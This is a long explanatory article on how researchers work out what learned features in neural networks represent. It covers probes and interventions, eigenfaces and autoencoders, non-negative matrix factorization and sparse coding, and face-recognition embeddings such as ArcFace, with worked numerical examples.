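# What learned features in neural networks represent: compression, reuse and templates

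## What is a learned feature, and how can one tell what it represents?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a name or the next word, through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers used in this arithmetic. A learned feature is a property of the input that the network computes partway through and can use in later steps. A network for face photographs may compute how sharply a dark eyebrow stands out against the skin, or whether the person wears glasses, although no programmer wrote a rule for either.

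Engineers used to design such features by hand. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) called that work important but labour-intensive and argued for algorithms that discover features from data. A hand-made feature comes with a description because somebody had to think of it first, but a learned feature is a string of numbers with no label, so people have to work out afterwards what it represents.

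### Neurons, layers and directions

The basic element of a network is the neuron, or unit. It has a number, called a weight, for each of its inputs, and the list of these weights is its weight vector. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products, which gives the dot product of the input and the weight vector. It then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With ReLU, the output is ReLU(w · x + b), where x is the input, w the weight vector and b the bias.

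Take a unit that covers a patch of nine pixels, three rows of three, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its weights are +1 for each pixel in the top row, 0 for the middle row and −1 for the bottom row, and its bias is −1. If the top row reads 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and the bottom row 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, the dot product is 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2. Adding the bias gives 1.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Here is the same unit on four patches of a face:

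| Patch | Top row | Bottom row | Dot product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright forehead above a dark eyebrow | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Cheek with a soft shadow below it | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Evenly lit cheek | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark eyebrow above a bright eyelid | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | −2.2 | 0 |

The unit responds strongly to light above dark, a sixth as strongly to a faint version of the same pattern, and not at all to the pattern upside down.

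A layer is a set of neurons that run in parallel, usually on the same input, each with its own weights. The list of their outputs for one input is the layer's activation vector. One can picture it as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The next layer takes this vector as its input. A neuron there could combine "light above dark" with "dark above light" just below it and so respond to a thin dark bar, which roughly resembles an eyebrow.

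A feature can belong to a single neuron, or it can be a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its activation vector for some photograph is (3, 1). The strength of the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) is the dot product 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which depends on both neurons. The first neuron's own activation is the special case of the direction (1, 0). A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Some features may lie along a curved set of points instead of a straight line.

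Training starts with random weights and a loss, a formula that scores how wrong the network's output is. If the network must redraw a face, the loss can be the pixel-by-pixel difference in brightness between the drawing and the original. If it must recognise people, the loss can be a penalty for naming the wrong person. An algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. The procedure doesn't assign a job to any particular neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the designers' role this way in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

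Much of the evidence on features comes from transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or, for images, small square patches), and starts with one vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token's position as a running sum, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. Attention heads move information between positions. The dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another determines how much the first takes from the second. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers consist of neurons like the one above and work on each position separately. At the end, the network converts the final vector into a score for every possible answer,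 such as every possible next token. The paper points out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual entries are therefore not special, and directions are the natural place to look for features there.

### Compression, reuse and templates

People describe learned features in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is that features compress the input into a shorter summary. This claim has to be about information, meaning which details of the input the network keeps and which it discards, because counting numbers is a poor test. A face network may reduce a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, which holds 10,000 numbers, to a few hundred, but many layers produce more numbers than they receive. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons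 as the residual stream has entries.

The reuse claim is that a single feature serves many inputs or many tasks. Bengio and colleagues gave the classic argument for why this should help. A system that sorts its inputs into ten clusters can tell ten kinds of input apart, while ten features that can each be on or off, in any combination, can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The gain arises because each feature responds to many inputs that otherwise have little in common, as an eyebrow detector does to the faces of strangers. They also hypothesised that different tasks depend on overlapping sets of underlying factors, so that what a network learns for one task helps with another. This hypothesis goes further, and sharing a feature across faces is not evidence for it.

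Another claim is that a feature is a template, a stored pattern that the network compares with its input. The unit in the table fits this well. Its weights form a small picture of light above dark, and the dot product measures how well each patch matches it. Deeper in a network, the match is harder to visualize because the stored pattern is made of other features rather than pixels.

Compression, reuse and templates do not imply one another. A zip file can compress a photograph of a face, but no part of the file represents the nose. A network with one unit per known person, each storing an average picture of that person, would consist of templates but reuse almost nothing.

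### What makes a feature active

The most direct way to find out what a feature represents is to run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate it most. Much early work on modern networks did this. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus visualised an image network in 2014 and saw edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones. Barez and colleagues also describe how other researchers examined language networks neuron by neuron and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

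The method's reliability depends on the choice of inputs. The unit in the table would respond as strongly to a white wall above a dark skirting board as to a forehead above an eyebrow. If it were tested only on portraits, its strongest responses might well come from foreheads above eyebrows, and "eyebrow detector" would look like a sensible name. A strong response also doesn't show that the signal matters to the output, because the weights that lead onward from the unit might all be close to zero.

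### What a probe can decode

A second method starts from a property that people already have a name for, such as past or present tense, or the presence of glasses. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from activation vectors. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance. The network computes a score of 0 for class zero and Z − 2 for class one, and outputs the class with the higher score. The score for class one is always below 0, so the network outputs class zero every time and is wrong half the time. A probe could still predict the correct answer perfectly from the score for class one, which is −2 when Z is 0 and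 −1 when Z is 1.

Something similar happens in real models. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a language model answered incorrectly, a probe on its last layer still picked out the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

Networks also hold information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes could still tell past from present about 78% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained on both tenses. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, but it was again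 about the same whether or not tense was useful in training.

Their cleanest test used strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, while the researchers scattered the letter c at random over half the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a c with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers shrank the network's internal vector from 600 numbers to as few as 10, the network did its task as well as before, but the probe became less accurate. This bears on the compression claim because, at least in this toy example, the network kept irrelevant detail when it had room and kept less of it when space was short.

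### What changes when someone alters it

To learn whether the network uses a feature, one has to remove it, strengthen it or swap in its value from another input, and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random.

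| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe finds the starts of phrases more easily than grammatical roles, yet BERT predicted words just as well without the information about phrase starts. Removing grammatical role meant deleting 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has at that layer, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much (the random column). The drop to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical role in particular. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy much more than the random control did. In these tests,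 BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase starts slightly.

A signal can also affect a network's output even when a probe decodes it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black shapes on an empty background. They took the activation vector at one shape's position in a picture of two shapes and transplanted it to the same shape's position in a picture of one. In the middle layers this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes could recover the count only poorly from those vectors. In the final layers probes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but transplanting the vectors had no effect. They suggest that by then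 the network has probably already gathered the count at the separate position from which it reads its answer, so it no longer uses the information that remains at the shapes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down the direction of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, another Google language model, into smaller features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a long list of learned directions. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%.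 When the features were chosen on half the data and tested on the other half, those high on both lists still flipped more answers than the probe-only features, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to causally affect the model's behaviour. They also allow for concepts that people have no words for, which probes will tend to miss because somebody has to label the examples first. If strengthening one direction makes a chatbot refuse more requests, that direction plays a part in refusal, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

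## What does a network learn when it must reconstruct faces?

A network trained to reproduce its input, called an autoencoder, could copy every pixel and learn nothing about faces. Designers prevent this by making a middle layer, the bottleneck, much narrower than the picture. The layers up to the bottleneck are the encoder, and the remaining ones are the decoder. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) gives these standard terms. If a photograph has 10,000 pixels and the bottleneck has 40 neurons, the decoder must redraw the face from 40 numbers, called the face's code.

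A network can reconstruct faces from a short code only because faces resemble one another. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, Turk and Pentland (1991) pointed out that a 256 by 256 pixel image is a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions, and that faces fill only a small region of it. Most points in that space look like static. The decoder's weights can hold what all faces have in common, so the code only has to specify how one face differs from the rest.

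### Eigenfaces

Turk and Pentland, at the MIT Media Laboratory, did not train a network by small weight adjustments. They calculated the features directly, in four steps:

1. Average the training faces pixel by pixel and subtract this mean face from each of them. What remains is positive where a face is lighter than average and negative where it is darker.
2. Form the covariance matrix, which has one entry for every pair of pixels. The entry is the average, over the training faces, of the product of the two pixels' deviations. It is large if the two pixels tend to be light together and negative if one tends to be light when the other is dark.
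3. Take the matrix's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix stretches without changing its direction, and the stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is the variance of the faces along that pattern. The leading eigenvector is therefore the direction in which the faces differ most. The next one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Store each face as a few coefficients. The coefficient for eigenvector u is the dot product u · (x − mean), where x is the face. To redraw the face, start from the mean face and add each eigenvector multiplied by its coefficient.

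This is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, applied to pictures. Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so we can display it as an image. The image looks like a ghostly face, which is why it is called an "eigenface". It is lighter or darker than plain grey wherever the training faces differ from one another, and it need not correspond to an eye or a nose.

For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, the covariance matrix in step 3 has 16,384 rows and as many columns, so its eigenvectors are hard to compute directly. Turk and Pentland computed them from a much smaller matrix. Put the mean-subtracted faces side by side as the columns of a matrix A, so that the covariance matrix is AAᵀ, up to a constant. With 16 faces, AᵀA is only 16 by 16. If v is an eigenvector of AᵀA with a nonzero eigenvalue μ, then AᵀAv = μv. Multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = μ(Av), so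 Av is an eigenvector of the large matrix. Each eigenface is therefore a weighted sum of the mean-subtracted training faces, so the choice of training faces limits which features can exist.

A small number of eigenfaces is enough to reconstruct faces that resemble the training set. Turk and Pentland cite Sirovich and Kirby, who in 1987 used 115 carefully controlled photographs of white men and found that about 40 eigenfaces reproduced cropped faces with a pixel error of about 2%. Each face can then be stored as 40 numbers, plus a set of pictures that all the faces share.

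Turk and Pentland tested whether the coefficients could also identify people. They photographed 16 people in every combination of three head orientations, three head sizes and three lighting conditions, and stored the pictures at several resolutions, which gave more than 2,500 images. Each training set held one picture per person, all taken under the same conditions, and they kept seven eigenfaces. The system matched every other image to the person whose stored coefficients were closest. In a second experiment, it could reject a face as unknown if no stored person's coefficients were close enough.

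| What differed from the training pictures | Correct, with no rejections | Rejections needed for 100% accuracy | Correct, with 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 96% | 19% | 100% |
| Head orientation | 85% | 39% | 94% |
| Head size | 64% | 60% | 74% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Changes in head size reduce accuracy the most because an eigenface works pixel by pixel. If the head shrinks, the pixel that used to fall on an eye now falls on the forehead or the cheek. The background also made up a significant part of the images, so these figures do not measure recognition from faces alone.

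Countless images share the same seven coefficients, so the coefficients alone can't show that a picture is a face. Turk and Pentland therefore also measured the distance between each image and its reconstruction. The distance was 29.8 and 58.5 for two training faces, and 5,217.4 for an image that was not a face. Reconstruction error can thus be used to detect faces, though not to tell whose face it is.

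### What the best reconstruction can leave out

Seven eigenfaces reconstruct a face only roughly, and Turk and Pentland wrote that identification does not require an accurate reconstruction. But PCA ranks patterns by how much of the pixel variation they account for, and the largest variation in a set of photographs may have nothing to do with identity.

A face of four pixels is enough to show this. Let the mean face have brightness 5 at every pixel, and let every face be

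mean + c₁(1, 1, 1, 1)/2 + c₂(1, −1, 1, −1)/2.

The coefficient c₁ is the lighting, +4 for bright and −4 for dim. The coefficient c₂ is the person, +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben. There are four possible photographs, all equally common:

| Photograph | c₁ | c₂ | Pixels | Redrawn from c₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, bright | +4 | +1 | 7.5, 6.5, 7.5, 6.5 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Ben, bright | +4 | −1 | 6.5, 7.5, 6.5, 7.5 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
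| Ana, dim | −4 | +1 | 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Ben, dim | −4 | −1 | 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

The covariance matrix has 4.25 wherever the row and column numbers are both odd or both even, and 3.75 everywhere else. Multiplying it by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 16 times that vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 1, −1) gives the same vector back. The variances are therefore 16 for lighting and 1 for identity. With room for only one component, PCA keeps lighting, which accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the variance. No reconstructed pixel is off by more than 0.5, but Ana and Ben have the same code, so nothing that works from the code can tell them apart. Keeping the other component would discard 94% of the variance but identify both people every time, so training a network to name the person would favor keeping it.

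Lighting can cause errors even when the system keeps both components. Suppose it has stored Ana in bright light, at (4, 1), and Ben in dim light, at (−4, −1). A dim photograph of Ana, at (−4, 1), is 8 units from Ana and 2 from Ben, so the system misidentifies her as Ben. If both stored pictures are bright, the photograph is slightly closer to Ana (8 units) than to Ben (8.25), so the system identifies her correctly. Turk and Pentland's training sets used the same lighting for everyone, which makes recognition easier. Engineers often drop the first three eigenfaces before comparing people, because these mostly reflect lighting.

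### A linear autoencoder finds the space, not the eigenfaces

Turk and Pentland noticed that a small network could carry out their method. The weights into each hidden neuron are an eigenface, the neuron's output is that eigenface's coefficient, and the weights out of the neuron are the same eigenface. The network has no ReLU or other nonlinear step, so it is a linear autoencoder. In their design, the eigenfaces come from the calculation above, but training the same network from random weights gives a different result.

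Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the squared error of such a network has a single minimum, where the network projects each input onto the subspace of the leading principal vectors. This subspace consists of every picture you can make by adding those vectors to the mean in any amounts. A network with 40 hidden neurons therefore reconstructs faces exactly as well as the first 40 eigenfaces do, but its neurons' weights usually look nothing like those eigenfaces.

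Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) give the reason in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. If the encoder's weights are a matrix W₁ and the decoder's are W₂, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Any invertible matrix G mixes the hidden neurons in a way that can be undone. Replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ gives the output W₂G⁻¹GW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. The loss depends only on the output, so it cannot favour one mixture over another.

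In the four-pixel world, an autoencoder with two hidden neurons could compute c₁ and c₂, as PCA does, or equally well c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂. Its encoder patterns for the second pair would be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), so one neuron would add up the odd-numbered pixels and the other the even-numbered ones. Both pairs allow perfect reconstruction. But with the second pair, neither neuron alone gives the lighting or the person exactly, because each responds to both. To identify the person, one has to subtract one neuron's output from the other's. Plaut notes that the numbers in such mixed codes are no longer uncorrelated or sorted by variance, and that one can't shorten the code by dropping the last few. Here the two neurons' outputs have a correlation of 15/17, whereas c₁ and c₂ have none.

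In a mixture, what activates a neuron can also differ from what the neuron adds to the output. Suppose one neuron computes c₁ and the other computes c₁ + c₂. To reconstruct the face correctly, the weights leading out of the c₁ neuron must be (0, 1, 0, 1). Overall brightness activates this neuron, but it brightens only the second and fourth pixels, and the other neuron supplies the rest of the reconstruction. Someone who labelled the c₁ neuron from its inputs would therefore describe it differently from someone who looked at its effect on the output.

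L2 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that engineers often add to keep weights small, removes part of this freedom. With the penalty, only rotations and reflections of the hidden neurons remain free, and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are identical, so the mismatch in the previous paragraph cannot arise. Plaut originally claimed to have proved that a standard matrix calculation on a linear autoencoder's decoder weights can recover the principal directions. Kunin and colleagues found this surprising, read the code and saw that the training had used L2 regularization. They then proved the result for networks with the penalty. Plaut withdrew the original proof, and the paper now presents the claim as a hypothesis.

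The penalty also discards information. If its strength is λ and the squared coefficients of a component add up to σ² over the training set, the network reconstructs that component at 1 − λ/σ² of its true size, and not at all once λ reaches σ². For the four photographs, σ² is 64 for lighting and 4 for identity. At λ = 1, the network reconstructs lighting at 98% of its true size and the difference between Ana and Ben at 75%. At λ = 4, that difference disappears from the reconstruction, even though a second neuron is available to represent it.

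*Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) showed that the choice among equivalent solutions is not always random. When training uses small random batches of examples, the weights keep changing after the network has found the best subspace. The decoder's weights slowly grow and the encoder's shrink, until further growth would make the training steps unstable. The network's output barely changes during this process. In such a network, the size of a hidden neuron's activation depends more on how long training has run than on the face.

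According to *PCAE* (2026), other training methods recover the ordered eigenfaces themselves, by penalising the neurons unequally or by changing the loss, but these methods do not carry over to nonlinear autoencoders. *σ-PCA* (2023) notes that PCA cannot separate components of equal variance. If lighting in the four-pixel world also varied by only ±1, every pair of perpendicular patterns in the subspace would do equally well, so PCA would not necessarily return lighting and identity.

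Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that with ReLU, which is nonlinear, one can still double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the output, but one can no longer mix neurons freely. Treating individual neurons as the network's features is therefore more justified in a ReLU layer than in a linear one.

Nonlinear neurons can also pick up structure that PCA misses. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026), Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues built artificial data from two hidden factors plus noise. The factors were uncorrelated but still depended on each other, as they would if one tended to be high whenever the other was far from zero in either direction. The data were scaled so that the second factor added no extra variance. PCA and linear autoencoders found only the first factor. An autoencoder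 with a single nonlinear hidden neuron picked up both, provided its nonlinear function suited the data. Its reconstruction error on new data was higher than the linear network's, because a network that reconstructs everything from one pattern can do no better than the first principal component. Choosing the model with the lower error would therefore have meant choosing the one that missed the second factor, so the researchers suggest testing the representation on a small set of labelled examples.

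### How constraints turn whole faces into parts

Many sets of features can reconstruct the same faces, so the set that is learned depends on the designer's restrictions. PCA's patterns must be at right angles to one another, but their values and coefficients can be positive or negative. One eigenface can therefore make the mouth too bright and another can darken it again, so a single eigenface need not make sense on its own.

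Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) prevents this cancelling. It reconstructs each face, in raw brightness values without subtracting the mean, as a sum of stored pictures multiplied by coefficients. No pixel of a stored picture and no coefficient may be negative, so one picture cannot remove what another adds. A stored picture that combined glasses with a moustache would spoil the reconstruction of everyone who has only one of them, so storing the two separately works better. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) adds that a few stored pictures must serve many faces, which also favours small, shared pieces. In the comparison that *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) reproduces, PCA and NMF reconstruct faces about equally well, but some of the NMF pictures are recognisably eyes, noses or a mouth.

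Representing a face as parts helps when something covers some of it. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* reports that NMF handles a new photograph of someone in sunglasses better than PCA, because it can still closely approximate uncovered parts such as the lips or a moustache. Each eigenface covers the whole picture, so dark lenses can shift all of the PCA coefficients.

Sparse coding restricts the number of patterns in use. Its stored patterns are called atoms, and together they form a dictionary, which may contain more atoms than the picture has pixels. For a picture x and a dictionary D, the method looks for coefficients α that minimise

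½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by a chosen constant λ, and it drives most coefficients to exactly zero. The atoms must have limited length, because otherwise enlarging the atoms and shrinking the coefficients could make the penalty tiny. Sparse autoencoders use the same trade-off on a network's activation vectors instead of pictures.

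Atoms can be whole faces even when few of them are active. After subtracting the mean from the four photographs of Ana and Ben, a dictionary with atoms for lighting and identity needs coefficients of size 4 and 1 for each photograph, which add up to 5. If the dictionary instead has four atoms, each a copy of one photograph scaled to length 1, each photograph needs a single coefficient of √17, or about 4.12. The penalty is therefore lower for memorising the four photographs than for finding the two factors that produced them. A dictionary much smaller than the set of faces rules out this solution.

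Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) compared these methods and sparse PCA in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*. Sparse PCA limits the number of non-zero entries in both the patterns and the coefficients.

| Method | Stored patterns | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | At right angles, either sign | Either sign, usually all in use |
| NMF | Never negative | Never negative |
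| Sparse coding | Either sign, limited length | Mostly zero |
| Sparse PCA | Adjustable share of zeros | Mostly zero |

The researchers used 2,429 faces of 19 by 19 pixels, 2,414 faces of 192 by 168 pixels and 100,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ordinary photographs. Each method learned 49 patterns for each set of faces and 64 for the patches. For sparse coding and sparse PCA, they set the penalty so that each picture used about ten patterns. PCA's patterns spread across the whole picture on all three sets. NMF's patterns were more localised on both sets of faces but not on the patches, where sparse coding did find localised patterns. Only sparse PCA let the researchers set how much of each pattern was zero. They compared the patterns by eye and did not score how part-like each one was, but NMF's failure to find localised patterns in ordinary photographs indicates that its parts depend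 on the data as well as on excluding negative numbers.

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, found the same dependence within faces. He first reproduced Lee and Seung's well-known finding that NMF breaks faces into mouths, noses and eyes, using the same 19-by-19 pictures. When he ran NMF on the ORL face database, he got patterns that covered the whole face. Following earlier researchers who had seen the same thing, he attributes the difference mainly to the ORL faces being less well aligned. When mouths fall in different places in different photographs, no single patch of pixels can represent them all.

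The photographs of Ana and Ben show that banning negative numbers does not always determine whether the stored pictures are parts or whole faces. NMF with two stored pictures can redraw all four photographs exactly from (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which are parts. It can also redraw them exactly from the two dim photographs, (3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5), which are whole faces. For example, Ana in bright light is 5/3 of the first plus 2/3 of the second.

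Hoyer's remedy was to set the sparseness directly. For a list x of n numbers he defined it as

(√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1),

which is 0 when all the numbers are equal in size and 1 when only one of them is not zero. The part (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.59 and the dim photograph of Ana scores 0.03, so a demand for sparse pictures settles the choice between them. On the ORL faces, raising the required sparseness of the stored pictures turned whole-face patterns into local ones, and the result was similar over a range of settings.

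Hoyer could also get whole faces instead of parts from the well-aligned faces. This happened when he required a sparseness of only 0.2 in the stored pictures. It also happened when he left the pictures unrestricted and required a sparseness of 0.8 in the coefficients, because each picture then had to account for more of a face by itself. He concludes that the experimenter has to decide what should be sparse. A doctor studying disease patterns might want sparse coefficients, because most patients have few diseases, but not sparse patterns, because one disease can cause many symptoms.

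## What does a network learn when it must tell faces apart?

An autoencoder's loss counts every pixel, so a change in lighting can affect it more than the difference between two people. A face recognition network doesn't have to reconstruct the image, and its loss falls when photographs of the same person produce similar outputs and photographs of different people produce different ones, however much the lighting, pose or hairstyle changes the pixels.

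### Training on names, comparing by angles

Engineers usually train such a network to name the person in a photograph. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used up to 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. Its network turns each photograph, cropped to 112 by 112 pixels, into a vector x of 512 numbers. The final layer holds a vector of 512 weights, Wⱼ, for each person j, and that person's score is the dot product of Wⱼ and x.

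The names are used only during training. A phone or a border gate has to recognise people the network has never seen, so Deng and colleagues discard the final layer after training and keep the vector x, which is the face embedding. Biometrics engineers call it a template, but "face embedding" avoids confusion with the stored patterns that neurons match against their inputs.

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes the two stages of a working system. At enrolment, the system stores the embedding of a known person. At recognition, it computes the embedding of a new photograph, scores its similarity to the stored ones and compares the scores with a threshold. A common score is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

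*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) measured ArcFace similarity on a set of celebrity photographs. Two photographs of the same person had an average similarity of 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.17, while photographs of different people averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.3 would reject about one in eight pairs showing the same person and accept about one in thirty pairs showing different people. The best systems make far fewer errors on good photographs. Kim and colleagues cite a US government test that matched border photographs against 12.4 million visa faces and missed the right person 0.13% of the time.

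Naming people correctly does not guarantee embeddings that compare well. The standard loss is close to zero as soon as the right person's score is comfortably ahead, even if that person's photographs are still widely scattered. Deng and colleagues therefore make the task harder during training. They scale x and every Wⱼ to length 1, so that each dot product is the cosine of an angle θⱼ, and add a margin m to the angle for the right person, y. The loss for one photograph is

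−ln [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θⱼ) ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other people, s is 64 and m is 0.5 radians, or 28.65°.

Suppose the training set has two people, and a photograph lies 60° from the right person's vector and 70° from the other person's. Without the margin, the scores are 64 × 0.5 = 32 and 64 × 0.342 = 21.9. The loss is about 0.00004, so training on this photograph would hardly change the network. With the margin, the right person's score becomes 64 × cos 88.65° = 1.5 and the loss is about 20.4. The loss stays high until the photograph is 28.65° closer to its own person's vector than to the other one.

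Other methods put the margin elsewhere. *ExpFace* (2025) describes three classic versions: SphereFace multiplies the angle, CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine, and ArcFace adds to the angle. Deng and colleagues argue that even small differences in the margin can have a large effect on training. The original SphereFace, for example, needed the standard loss alongside its own to keep training from diverging. They tuned each margin and tested how often each method could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. ArcFace was the most accurate on all three test sets, narrowly ahead of CosFace. On a standard set, ArcFace was right 99.53% of the time, CosFace 99.51% and SphereFace 99.11%. On a harder set, the figures were 95.56%, 95.44% and 94.38%.

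Training turns each person's vector Wⱼ into something close to an average of that person's embeddings. With ArcFace, Wⱼ lay 14.29° from the centre of the person's embeddings in the training data, compared with 44.26° for another loss. The angle between an individual photograph's embedding and its person's vector fell from about 90° at the start of training to about 30° at the end. At 30°, three quarters of the embedding's squared length lies along the person's vector (cos² 30° = 0.75). The remaining quarter lies in other directions, so the embedding can also hold information unrelated to the person's identity.

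### Weights grow where the answer is sensitive

The loss determines which differences between photographs should count. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general rule for how the weights come to reflect this.

In a layer with weight matrix W, each row holds one neuron's weights, and the matrix WᵀW has an entry for every pair of inputs. If the inputs are pixels, the diagonal entry for a pixel is the sum of the squares of all the weights that multiply it, so a large entry means that the layer as a whole responds strongly to that pixel. Mixing the neurons by a rotation R changes W to RW but does not change WᵀW, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. The matrix WᵀW therefore describes what the layer as a whole responds to, but not which neuron responds to what.

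Now consider how much the network's output f would change if someone altered each input slightly. These rates of change form the gradient ∇f, a list with one number per input. Multiplying the gradient as a column by itself as a row, ∇f ∇fᵀ, gives a matrix of the same size as WᵀW. Its average over the training examples is the average gradient outer product. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that in a trained network the two matrices are proportional at every layer i:

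WᵢᵀWᵢ ∝ (1/n) Σₚ ∇fᵢ(hᵢ(xₚ)) ∇fᵢ(hᵢ(xₚ))ᵀ

Here hᵢ(xₚ) is the input that layer i receives for example p, n is the number of examples, and fᵢ is the part of the network from layer i onwards. A layer's weights should therefore be largest along the input directions that change the answer most.

They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as glasses or smiling. Their networks were fully connected, so every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. To detect glasses, they trained two networks of the same shape, one with its first layer frozen at its random starting weights. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the network whose first layer was trained made clearly fewer errors on new photographs. The diagonal of its WᵀW, drawn as a picture, had formed a pattern corresponding to glasses.

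For four other attributes, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer was 0.993 (stubble), 0.970 (neckties), 0.998 (smiling) and 0.991 (rosy cheeks). In a network with five hidden layers trained to detect rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in layers two to five. Across 121 tasks that used tables of data instead of pictures, the median correlation was above 0.85.

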